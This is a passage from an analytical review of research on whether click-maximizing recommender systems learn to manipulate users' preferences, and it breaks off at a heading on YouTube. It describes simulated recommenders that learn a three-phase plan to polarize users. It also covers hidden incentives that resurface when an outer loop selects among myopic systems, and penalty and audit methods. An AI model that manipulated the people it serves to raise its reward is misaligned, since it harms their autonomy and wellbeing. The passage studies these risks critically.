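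One possible remedy is for a company to estimate a user's interests at the start, then reward the software for the clicks that the estimate predicts instead of the clicks it gets. The software would then get no reward for changing the user's interests. But someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed based on their old interests.

### A two-step example

Suppose that a neutral post earns 0.4 clicks on average. A partisan post earns only 0.3, but it changes the user, who then clicks on the next partisan post with a probability of 0.6. Over two steps, the main options are worth:

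neutral, then neutral: 0.4 + 0.4*γ*

partisan, then partisan: 0.3 + 0.6*γ*

A myopic system, with *γ* at 0, shows the neutral post. The partisan option is worth more when 0.2*γ* is greater than 0.1, so a system planning two steps shows partisan posts if it values the next step at more than half the present one. (Mixing the two kinds of post is always worse.)

If the change is permanent and the system looks ahead indefinitely, *γ* only has to exceed one-third for the plan to be worthwhile, because the system loses 0.1 once and gains 0.2 at every later step. But few people become partisans after one post. If the user changes only after *k* partisan posts in a row, the system loses 0.1 on each of them, and *γ*ᵏ must exceed one-third.

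| Partisan posts needed to change the user | *γ* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

Whether a system learns to change what users want depends partly on the length of time over which platforms train it to maximize engagement. The more slowly people change, the longer that period has to be.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, gives a more general result. In its model, a user has two possible sets of tastes, and a system can permanently switch the user from the first to the second. If the best average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always do best by making the switch. Switching loses only a limited amount of reward, while the gain grows with every step the system counts.

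Making systems myopic doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose partisan posts earned 0.45 clicks from the start, instead of 0.3. A myopic system would show them because they immediately earn more clicks than neutral posts, and the user would still become a partisan. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, this isn't user tampering, because the system would show the same posts even if they had no effect on the user.

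Some harmful influence depends on a short horizon. Clickbait, an example from Carroll and colleagues, raises engagement at first but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system optimizing over a longer horizon would account for that loss, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon can thus remove the incentive for one kind of influence while creating an incentive for another.

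### More predictable or easier to engage?

Russell says the algorithms make users more predictable. The simulation paper he cited to the Senate, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, says in its abstract that long-horizon systems have an incentive to make users "easier to satisfy". These are different goals, as a few invented users illustrate.

| User | Clicks per 100 posts | How often the best guess about a click is right |
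|---|---|---|
| Never clicks | 0 | 100% |
| Clicks occasionally | 10 | 90% |
| Moderate who clicks on half of everything | 50 | 50% |
| Known partisan, shown only their own side's posts | 90 | 90% |
| Enthusiast who clicks on nearly everything | 90 | 90% |

A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but worthless to a system that maximizes clicks. Turning the occasional clicker into the moderate one would produce five times as many clicks but make them much harder to predict. A system that maximizes clicks would therefore favor that change, while one that maximizes predictability would avoid it.

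Russell's account fits the step from moderate to partisan, which makes the user both more predictable and more engaged. But a click-maximizing system benefits from the higher engagement, because the partisan clicks on 90% of posts instead of 50%. Predictability matters only because it lets the system select the posts the partisan will click on. If the system had no information about which side the partisan was on and picked a side at random for each post, it would get 45 clicks per 100 posts, assuming the partisan ignores the other side, compared with 50 from the moderate.

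A user with many enthusiasms engages as much as a partisan and is easier to serve, because almost any post will interest them. So an incentive to make people easier to engage isn't necessarily an incentive to make them extreme. To conclude that the system will make people extreme, Russell must also claim that it is easier to turn them into partisans than to interest them in more things. This claim about people may be true, but the formal argument doesn't support it.

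Predictability may still be the goal for the part of a feed that estimates the probability of each click. Engineers train these models to be accurate whether or not anyone clicks, so a user who never clicks is ideal because that behavior is easy to predict.

### How the incentive can return to a myopic system

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study that kind of model in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For a feed, those inputs are its users. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may drive moderates away, or it may change the interests of the people who stay. Only the second is a preference shift, but either can make the remaining users easier to predict.

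Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behavior would improve a learning system's score. They call that incentive hidden if the system wouldn't learn the behavior even with unlimited training. Making a system myopic is meant to hide the incentive to change users, since the benefits of changing them come too late to affect what the system learns. The researchers tested whether the incentive stays hidden when an outer loop selects among several myopic systems.

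In one test, a system played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it one point at the next step, the same ratio of loss to gain as in the example of the partisan posts. The system had a *γ* of 0, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. When the population was large and replacements were frequent, the systems often learned to cooperate, giving up immediate points for later ones, even though the rewards and the discount factor had not changed.

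This can happen because the outer loop scores the systems over several steps. It can also happen when the outer loop scores only one step, because a system that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago and is already benefiting from that. For the same reasons, a company's A/B tests could favor a feed that changes its users, even if its software optimizes only for the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose software tried to predict which article each type of user would click on. When an outer loop selected the most accurate of 20 systems every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster and typically ended up with just one type. The outer loop increased these shifts among systems that were more than 60% accurate but reduced them among less accurate ones. Perhaps only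 fairly capable systems can take advantage of the incentive.

The simulation shows that if readers' interests change, selecting among myopic systems can speed up the change. It isn't evidence that real readers' interests change, because it assumes that showing people an article always makes them more interested in its topic. Krueger and colleagues themselves call it an "extremely crude representation of reality".

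Population-based training is also much more intensive than anything platforms are known to do with A/B tests. Each simulated system had its own users throughout, and the outer loop copied the best-performing ones every few steps. An A/B test compares a few versions once, so it can only reward changes in users that happen during the test.

The researchers tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the systems through different copies of the environment, so that any benefit from cooperating went to whichever system came next. A platform could similarly reassign users to different versions of its feed every day. The rotation worked well in the simple tests but failed in the simulated news service, the case most like a real feed.

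### Would the gain be too small to matter?

An incentive to change users' preferences may exist in theory but be too weak for current software to act on. zdgroff (2021) raised this objection to Russell in an online forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences, but thought that doing so is hard, and that any gain from it would be hidden by noise and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like.

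Noise is the weaker part of the objection, because a large platform can average it out. Suppose a month of partisan posts raises a user's click rate from 40% to 40.2%. Nobody could detect that in one person's history. But if a company compared two groups of half a million people, counting one post per person, the difference would be about twice the typical error due to chance, and large platforms have far more data than that.

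The point about present tastes is stronger. If posts differ by tens of percentage points in their immediate appeal but only by hundredths of a point in their later effects, the later effects will change the order only when two posts are almost tied in immediate appeal. Near ties must be common when software chooses among hundreds of posts, so the later effects would still bias the feed slightly. But that bias would be much weaker than the mechanism Russell blames for the resurgence of fascism.

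Some replies defended Russell. A user called nora argued that if people's preferences are malleable and the algorithms are good enough to detect this, there will be strong pressure toward the behavior he describes. Nora thought both conditions probably hold. Ozzie Gooen pointed to stories of partisan news channels making people more extreme, and suggested that an algorithm could have the same effect by leading people to such channels.

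zdgroff replied that news channels probably change people through prolonged exposure. To reproduce that, a recommender would have to suggest one partisan video after another, and the clicks on those videos would count for far more than any later change in the viewer's behavior. In other words, a system that recommended so many partisan videos would probably be doing it for the immediate clicks. Gooen thought prolonged exposure was easy to believe, given how much time people spend on YouTube, but acknowledged that his story was different from Russell's. In Gooen's version, the media change people's preferences and the algorithm only directs people to the media.

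Another user, reallyeli, preferred a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so the algorithm shows them more of it, and this makes them more extreme. When someone objected that it doesn't matter whether the algorithm radicalizes people "intentionally", reallyeli dropped the word and asked whether training would produce a different system if extreme content didn't make people more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it wouldn't, because such content also gets clicks in the short term. This question is close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's test.

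In the two-step example, the answer depends on whether partisan posts earn 0.3 or 0.45 clicks before the user has changed. The evidence on real feeds mostly suggests the higher figure. Rathje and colleagues' study of shares and the audit of Twitter both suggest that divisive posts already get more immediate engagement. If so, a system can show them without losing clicks. The simpler explanation can therefore account for what those studies found, though Russell's mechanism could also contribute. Even if the simpler explanation is right, a feed could make people more extreme as a side effect.

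zdgroff also objected that Russell seems to be claiming that algorithms change what people want, when they may only be changing what people know. A viewer who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its later videos without having acquired any new tastes. Gooen thought the line between preferences and information was thin, and asked which of them explains people's disagreements about abortion. He has a point, since someone may change their mind about abortion because of a fact, a value or a mixture of the two, and may not know which. But the distinction matters for deciding whether a feed has done anything wrong, because few people object to learning something true.

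### Who decides whether a change is bad?

If a feed has changed what someone wants, we can't use their new preferences to settle whether the change was bad, because the feed helped produce them. Their old preferences may not be enough to settle it either.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man named Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He hates the content at first, so the system receives a reward of −100, but once he has changed, it receives 100 each time it shows him more. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur therefore has a positive total by the third step. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, because the original Bob would never want to see such content, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist, while the later Bob would always want to see it.

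The same numbers could describe a piano teacher who makes a reluctant child practice scales and a child who grows up to love playing, so they don't show that the original Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a case's mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right standard, and that someone has to make a moral judgment about which influences are acceptable.

They compare eight possible objectives for a system whose users can change, and find problems with all of them. The table gives five.

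| Whose preferences the system serves | Problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards the system for converting Bob |
| The user's at the end | Rewards any influence that the user ends up approving of |
| The user's at the start | Can hold people to tastes they would have outgrown |
| Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| All the user's possible preferences, so that none is worse served than with no system | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

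The first row is closest to how long-horizon recommenders work, because these systems add up clicks, which reflect what the user likes at the time of each click. The third row can also lead a system to change people, although it seems safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

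More data wouldn't solve this problem. Even when Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has full information about a person's possible preferences and how those preferences change, it has no neutral way to choose among them.

One possible standard is what people want to want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* defines a meta-preference as a preference about another preference. One of the researchers behind the paper dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. If a recipe app gradually gave this person a taste for mushrooms, the change would be welcome. Someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys something but wishes they didn't, so a feed that strengthened that taste would make things worse by their own standard.

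People also care how their preferences change. Someone might be glad to develop an interest in economics by reading about it, but resent developing the same interest because an app had worn them down. A recommender that could predict the effect of a film or video could request consent first, much as film ratings warn people about content before they watch.

Meta-preferences are useful as a standard because they tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it probably won't change their wish to be healthy. But meta-preferences can change too, and the paper acknowledges that a recommender might change a user's meta-preferences first, and that the new ones would then permit it to change the user's other preferences. The paper leaves open how easy that would be.

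Another approach is to object to the system's incentive to change preferences without judging the preferences that result. Krueger and colleagues say it is often better for a system to have no incentive to change people's preferences than to have an incentive to preserve them, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. This avoids having to decide which Bob is right. But it gives no grounds for objecting to a myopic feed that shows people partisan posts for the immediate clicks and makes them partisans by accident.

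## What do simulations of preference manipulation show?

A recommender's incentive to change people's preferences matters only if its algorithm can learn how to change them. Few ethics boards would let researchers train a recommender to radicalize real people, so researchers have mostly used simulated users, whose tastes change according to rules the researchers write. These simulations can show whether an algorithm learns to exploit the rules, but not whether real people's tastes change in the same way.

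### Polarizing users with the other side's posts

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender receives one point per click. Each user has a separate probability of clicking on posts from each source.

| User | Left-wing posts | Centrist posts | Right-wing posts |
|---|---|---|---|
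| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

These probabilities change only when a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing source. The user's chance of clicking on their own side's posts is then multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75%. Centrist users never change. The idea comes from a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

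The recommender used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each choice by trial and error. Its discount factor was 0.999, so the thirtieth click counted almost as much as the first. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple version because it provably converges on the best strategy. The deep-learning version that a large platform would need might settle on a harmless strategy even if a manipulative one got more clicks.

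The recommender learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it showed centrist and left-wing material to identify the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often than at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. The same phases appeared with more extreme users who were not included in training, and the algorithm learned this strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

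Whether the second phase is worthwhile depends on how strongly each opposing post affects the user. The figures below are for an invented case in which the recommender already knows the user is strongly left-wing and every right-wing post raises the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by the same proportion.

| Effect of each right-wing post | Right-wing posts in the best plan | Expected clicks from 30 posts |
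|---|---|---|
| +2% | 0 | 12.0 |
| +5% | 12 | 14.1 |
| +10% | 7 | 18.0 |

Below about 2.6% per post, the recommender does best by showing left-wing posts throughout. The result depends on assuming that opposing posts have a large and lasting effect, and that showing them loses only a few clicks, because simulated users never get annoyed and close the app. The assumption about polarization is also doubtful. In Levy's Facebook experiment, people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became slightly less hostile to that side.

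It is unclear how much the recommender gained from polarizing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a simple baseline that picks sources at random for the first ten posts, then sticks with whichever has the best click rate. They describe the rewards as similar. This worries them because the algorithm kept choosing the harmful strategy when a safer one did about as well, but it may also mean that the harmful strategy added little. The baseline doesn't isolate the gain from polarization, because about a third of its random posts come from the opposing side and so polarize users a little too. A recommender trained on users who never change would be a better comparison.

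In a follow-up, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained recommenders with rewards designed to encourage them to manipulate users' political beliefs. This danger is different because it requires an operator who wants to manipulate people. Sparr says the work isn't meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that it is possible with current technology.

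### Moving users to where they are predictable

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, the paper Russell cited to the Senate, uses a different model of how people change. It represents both tastes and items as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. The simulated users start with tastes near 130°.

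At each step, the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one, favoring good matches but choosing partly at random. The user then expects future feeds to resemble this one and tends to shift toward tastes that such feeds would satisfy, much as someone who moves to a seaside town may take up sailing. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

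The researchers also made some tastes more predictable than others, to give the recommender an incentive to make users more predictable. Users with tastes near 270° choose much less randomly than the rest, so they nearly always pick the best match and produce more engagement. Predictability has a second, weaker peak at 80°.

They then trained a long-horizon recommender, with a discount factor of 0.99, and an otherwise identical myopic one. The long-horizon system moved users far from their original tastes and concentrated them in one small region. The myopic system pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Under a random recommender, users stayed more spread out and drifted toward the opposite peak.

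The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. It had an incentive to shift users' tastes because the tastes that produced the most engagement were 140° away from where users started. If those tastes had been at 130°, where users started, the same algorithm would have had an incentive to keep them there. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that real settings won't necessarily have that property.

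### Measuring an unwanted shift

The paper's other contribution is a way to flag suspicious changes before a company deploys a recommender. Because it is hard to define a bad change in someone's tastes, the researchers start from "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be especially harmful, and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

*D* = Σ E[*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*s*ₜ]

Here *x*ₜ is the item the user picks at step *t*, *u*ₜ is the user's taste at that step, and *s*ₜ is the taste the user would have had under a safe shift. The dot stands for cosine similarity, E for the average over random outcomes, and Σ for the sum over all steps. The measure is high when users like what they get but would not have liked it under a safe shift.

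Suppose the safe option is for the user's taste to stay at 130°. If a recommender has moved that taste to 270° and serves an item that matches it perfectly, the item scores 1 by the new taste and −0.77 by the old one, which adds 1.77 to *D*. If the recommender has moved the taste only to 160°, a perfect match adds 0.13.

The researchers use two kinds of safe shift. One is no change at all, so any new interest would count as suspect. The other is the "natural" shift, their term for the change that would happen under a random recommender. They use this to approximate having no recommender, but a random feed also influences people, and someone without a recommender would presumably look for things they like. The researchers accept that these standards will penalize some harmless changes.

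They then trained a penalized recommender to maximize the sum of three scores, which measure how well the chosen items match users' actual tastes, their original tastes and their "natural" tastes.

| Total score by users' | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalized long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
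| All three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

By the combined score, the long-horizon system did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than the penalized one. The first comparison is more informative because neither system was trained on the combined score. The penalized system was trained to maximize it, so its win was expected. The researchers call its loss of engagement slight, but it got 30% less engagement than the ordinary long-horizon system, and less than even the myopic one. A company that cares about engagement would probably not adopt it voluntarily.

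A company also can't see its users' tastes, so it would have to estimate these scores. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories to infer tastes from what users were offered and what they chose, and then to predict how a new recommender would change them. The network ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst one's score. When they trained an unpenalized system on users simulated by the network, the network estimated its combined score at 7.17, while the true score was 3.36. The method also requires a good model of how tastes lead to choices, which would be hard to get for real people.

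### Drift without planning

The myopic recommender moved users even though it gained nothing from doing so. This can happen whenever consuming something strengthens the taste for it.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user with a separate level of interest in each of 100 items. The recommender shows five items at a time. An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. Clicking an item changes the user's interest in it by a small step, and ignoring it changes interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. For about half the items, the step is negative, so clicking makes the user less interested, as boredom might.

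When the step is positive, each click makes later clicks more likely. An item whose interest level starts at 1 gets clicked most of the time, so its level rises more often than it falls. With the largest step in the simulation, 0.01, the chance of a click rises from 73% to 95% after roughly 280 showings.

The researchers compared how fast five recommenders changed the user's interests over 5,000 steps. The fastest had information about which items would gain interest most quickly and showed only those. The second fastest had perfect information about the user's current interests and showed the five favorites, without accounting for future effects. Two systems that had to learn the user's interests by trial and error were slower, and random recommendations were slowest. Under every system except the random one, the user's strongest interests and the recommendations soon narrowed to the same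 five or so items.

A more accurate myopic system can therefore change people faster than a less accurate one, simply because it is better at finding what they like. (There was an odd exception. Adding a little noise to the perfectly informed system sped up the change, because it then stumbled on items that gained interest faster than the original favorites.)

Jiang and colleagues prove that if a recommender keeps showing an item, the user's interest in it will eventually become extreme under fairly mild conditions. Roughly, high interest must have some tendency to rise further and low interest some tendency to fall. Other rules for how interest changes don't have this effect. If each showing closes half the gap between the user's interest and a fixed level of 2, interest that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and settles at 2 however often the item appears. So the extreme result comes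 mostly from assuming that interest reinforces itself, and the recommender only determines how fast it happens. The researchers' best remedies are to keep recommending some items at random and to keep adding new ones, so that no single item has to appear repeatedly.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyze a similar process mathematically. As in the circle model, the match between a user's taste *p* and an item *q* is the cosine of the angle between them. After each recommendation, the taste becomes

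*p* + *η*(*p*·*q*)*q*,

which is then rescaled to length 1. The number *η* determines how impressionable the user is. People move toward items they like and away from items they dislike, and a stronger reaction moves them further.

Suppose that *η* is 0.2 and the recommender keeps showing an item that starts 60° from the user's taste. If the item points along the horizontal axis, *q* is (1, 0) and *p* is (0.5, 0.866), so the match is 0.5. The update adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the first coordinate, giving (0.6, 0.866). Rescaling gives (0.57, 0.82), which is 55° from the item. Each time the recommender shows the item again, the tangent of the angle shrinks by a factor of 1.2.

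| Times shown | Angle between taste and item | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 1 | 55° | 0.57 |
| 2 | 50° | 0.64 |
| 3 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 5 | 35° | 0.82 |
| 10 | 16° | 0.96 |

A lukewarm user becomes an enthusiast after ten showings. This makes maximizing ratings almost trivial, because the recommender can pick anything the user mildly likes and repeat it. In this example, repeating the item forever would sacrifice a total match equal to only about two and a half perfect recommendations. If the angle had started at 120°, the user would have moved away from the item at the same speed until they were its exact opposite.

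If a recommender gives every user the nearest available item, the preferences of a varied population cluster around those items. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". Unlike polarization, it can produce many clusters, but people within each one lose their initial differences.

They also ask how a recommender could avoid changing a user's taste. Repeating the item closest to that taste fails, since even that item gradually pulls the user toward it. Mixing several items can work if their pulls cancel out. For a user whose taste is at 0°, an equal mix of items at 30° and −30° keeps the average pull pointed at 0°. Their guarantee requires that a suitable range of items is available, that users become less impressionable over time, and that the recommender knows or infers the user's original taste.

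The model leaves out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern note evidence that people tire quickly of very similar content. If they do, showing a user the same thing ten times may make the user sick of it.

### An experiment with real readers

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested their model on people. Their ranking software lists ten articles about the same event in order of popularity. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds a bonus, *η*. The software doesn't plan or predict clicks. With full personalization, readers on the left, in the center and on the right each get a list based only on their own group's activity.

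The researchers first measured how 432 Americans behaved when given lists of articles in random order. People were about 9% more likely to click on an article than on an otherwise similar one a place below it, and they favored articles that matched their own politics. After clicking, about half of the readers with extreme views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of the others. In simulations based on these measurements, both personalization and the bonus led people to click on more extreme articles.

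In a second experiment, 1,534 participants used lists that changed in response to earlier participants' clicks. Some lists had no personalization and no bonus for likes or shares. Others had full personalization and a bonus of 100, so one like or share added as much popularity as 100 clicks. On the personalized lists, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and these extra clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist news. For right-wing readers, extreme right-wing articles moved up from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2.

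Each combination of topic and list type had only three separate runs, which is too few to test for differences between whole runs. Clicks within a run also influence one another, but the results held up when the researchers grouped consecutive clicks to allow for this. A bigger limitation is that they changed personalization and the engagement bonus together, so the experiment can't show how much the bonus contributed by itself. Their simulations suggest that personalization had the stronger effect on polarization.

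This is the best human evidence among these studies, but it doesn't show that preferences shifted. The readers in the model have fixed tastes, and its predictions still closely matched the pattern of real clicks. D'Ignazi and colleagues say they measured what people consumed, not whether their attitudes changed. People clicked on more extreme articles because those articles were higher on the list, which happened because the most extreme readers were the keenest to like and share. So users' clicks can become more extreme while their tastes stay the same, and a company looking only at clicks might not be able to tell whether tastes had changed.

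### Language models as simulated users

Some newer simulations replace the hand-written user with a language model that reads posts and responds in words. According to *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025), such work on recommenders began with RecAgent in 2023, and attempts to simulate filter bubbles are "still limited in depth". *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) describes several later studies that put language-model users on simulated social networks and compare recommendation algorithms or changes to the platform. It says some controlled comparisons of how recommendations affect opinions remain underexplored.

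If a language model plays the user, researchers no longer have to decide in advance that an opposing post raises someone's partisanship by 5%. But the simulated user must still change by some rule, and that rule is harder to inspect inside a language model. There is evidence that language models can reproduce some patterns in people's survey answers, but these simulations need a stronger test of whether a model that reads a thousand posts changes its mind as a person would.

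### What carries over to real feeds?

The models disagree about how people respond to what they see.

| Model | Effect of a post the user likes | Effect of a post the user dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | None | If it comes from the other side, the user likes their own side's posts more |
| *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* | Tastes shift toward what the feed offers | Tastes shift toward what the feed offers |
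| Jiang and colleagues (self-reinforcing items) | Interest in it tends to rise | Interest in it tends to fall |
| Dean and Morgenstern | Tastes shift toward it | Tastes shift away from it |
| D'Ignazi and colleagues | None | None |

These differences determine what a manipulative recommender should do. In the first model, it makes left-wing users more left-wing by showing them right-wing posts, but in the second, the same posts would make them more right-wing. Some people may well respond one way and some the other, but then a recommender would have to learn which users respond which way, and the average effect could be close to zero. None of the effect sizes in these models come from measured changes in real people's tastes.

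Learning the strategy would also be much harder on a real platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans's algorithm chose among three sources and could train repeatedly on the same five kinds of user, who changed within a few posts and were influenced only by the feed. A real user might change over months, and friends, news and elections would also affect what they clicked on. Kasirzadeh and Evans say their simulation shows user tampering is possible but reveals less about how it would appear in practice. They suggest testing a deep-learning version with more sources, longer histories and users who also change for reasons other than the recommendations.

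The simulations do answer one objection to Russell, that an algorithm would have to understand people to manipulate them. In one simulation, a simple learning rule given only counts of posts and clicks found a three-phase plan for polarizing its simulated users. If real people were malleable in the way that simulation assumes, and a platform rewarded its software for clicks over a long enough period, the software could exploit them without any concept of politics.

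The models of drift assume less capable software, so they fit today's mostly myopic feeds better. But in those models the change in taste is a side effect rather than a strategy. An auditor might be able to tell the two apart by looking for long runs of posts that the recommender predicted a user would ignore, well beyond what it needed to learn that user's tastes. A recommender following the three-phase plan would show such runs to some users, and drift alone would not explain them.

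## Have real recommenders changed users' tastes or made them more predictable?

Researchers can look up a simulated user's tastes at any moment, but they have to infer a real person's tastes from clicks, ratings and survey answers, all of which also depend on what the recommender has shown. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, the 2022 paper that Russell cited to the Senate, acknowledges that the degree of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Several experiments and audits come close to measuring it, but most of them provide more evidence about what people see than about what they want.

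### What would a good test look like?

People may watch more of something only because their feed offers more of it, so the test has to end with everyone choosing from the same set of channels. Ideally, nobody would have seen any of those channels before, which would help rule out zdgroff's alternative explanation that a feed changes only what people know about.

The test also needs a comparison group, because people's habits change on their own. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, built a simulation to explain an earlier finding that the items each user consumes grow more similar over time even without recommendations. In their model, recommendations counteract this narrowing but also make users more like one another. A company that blamed its recommender because its users' interests narrowed over a year could therefore be wrong, since the recommender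 may have reduced the narrowing.

Long studies without a comparison group are hard to interpret. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a 21-month observational study of the retailer LeShop, whose shoppers spent more and more on recommended items. The recommender may have changed what shoppers wanted to buy, or it may just have become better at predicting what they already wanted.

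Finally, the test has to last long enough for tastes to change, which could take months or years. None of the studies below meets all three requirements.

### Ratings that pull on other ratings

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, published by Adomavicius and colleagues in 2013, has the title closest to Russell's claim. In laboratory experiments, people watched television programs and rated them after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a recommender system. Their own ratings shifted toward the displayed rating, and shifted more the further the researchers moved it. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so having a number in mind doesn't fully explain it.

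Psychologists call this anchoring. A viewer who would otherwise have given a program three stars may give it four after seeing a predicted rating of five. They may have enjoyed it more because they expected to, or been unsure how to rate it and relied on the prediction. Either way, a rating given straight after a program can't show whether the viewer would choose a similar program next month.

Later work mostly treats anchoring as a distortion of people's ratings. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tests ways of removing it, which makes sense only if there is an underlying preference to recover. Correcting the ratings afterward worked badly, probably because anchoring affects different users and items very differently, so the paper recommends preventing it when people give their ratings.

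The experiments are good evidence that a recommender can influence what people say they like. But most social media feeds influence people by choosing posts, not by showing a predicted score next to each one.

### Podcasts on Spotify

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, directly tested the effect of how items are selected. For two weeks in 2019, Spotify showed a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen to 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. For a randomly chosen group, software picked the podcasts using each person's demographic information and music listening history. Everyone else saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country.

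Personalization raised the number of podcasts played by 29%, mainly by persuading more people to try one. It also narrowed what people heard. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *s*ᵢ ln *s*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the share of a person's listening that goes to category *i*, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their time equally between two categories scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average was 11.5% lower with personalization. That comparison is slightly unfair because personalization brought in extra listeners, who may have had narrower interests to begin with. But the researchers also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast anyway, and their score fell by 0.07, about a tenth of the gap between the comedy fan and the person with two interests.

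This could all be due to exposure, since a personalized shelf may contain less variety. To check, Holtz and colleagues looked at podcasts that people found through other parts of the app, such as the search page, where the experiment had changed nothing. Personalization increased listening there too, by 10%, and reduced its variety by 3%. The researchers suggest that personalized recommendations could therefore affect users' preferences. But people may have been searching for another episode of a show they had discovered on the shelf.

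The period after the experiment is more informative. Both groups then saw podcast recommendations about equally often, and Spotify later gave everyone the personalized shelf, so the two groups again had close to the same choices. The differences between them shrank quickly, and some disappeared, including in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't touched. Holtz and colleagues conclude that brief exposure to personalized recommendations doesn't seem to change what people listen to in the long run.

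The exposure was very small, though, because the shelf disappeared as soon as someone played or followed any podcast. Many of those who responded were therefore nudged only once. Nobody would expect one podcast to change a person's taste permanently, and Holtz and colleagues say they couldn't measure the effect of long-term exposure.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether recommenders narrow what people consume. Holtz and colleagues cite one on a news site in which personalization reduced the variety of what each person read, and another in which introducing recommendations left the variety of each person's choices unchanged or slightly increased it. They think the results differ partly because of the algorithms and partly because of how each team measured variety.

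Spotify's data give mixed evidence on whether a platform would benefit from narrowing people's tastes. In an experiment reported in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) found that recommendations worked better on users with less varied listening. That fits Russell's idea that some users are easier to serve than others. But in the same study's observational data, as Holtz and colleagues report, people with varied tastes were less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to start paying. If variety keeps them there, broadening people's tastes would help a system maximize subscriptions over several years.

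### Did YouTube radicalize its viewers?

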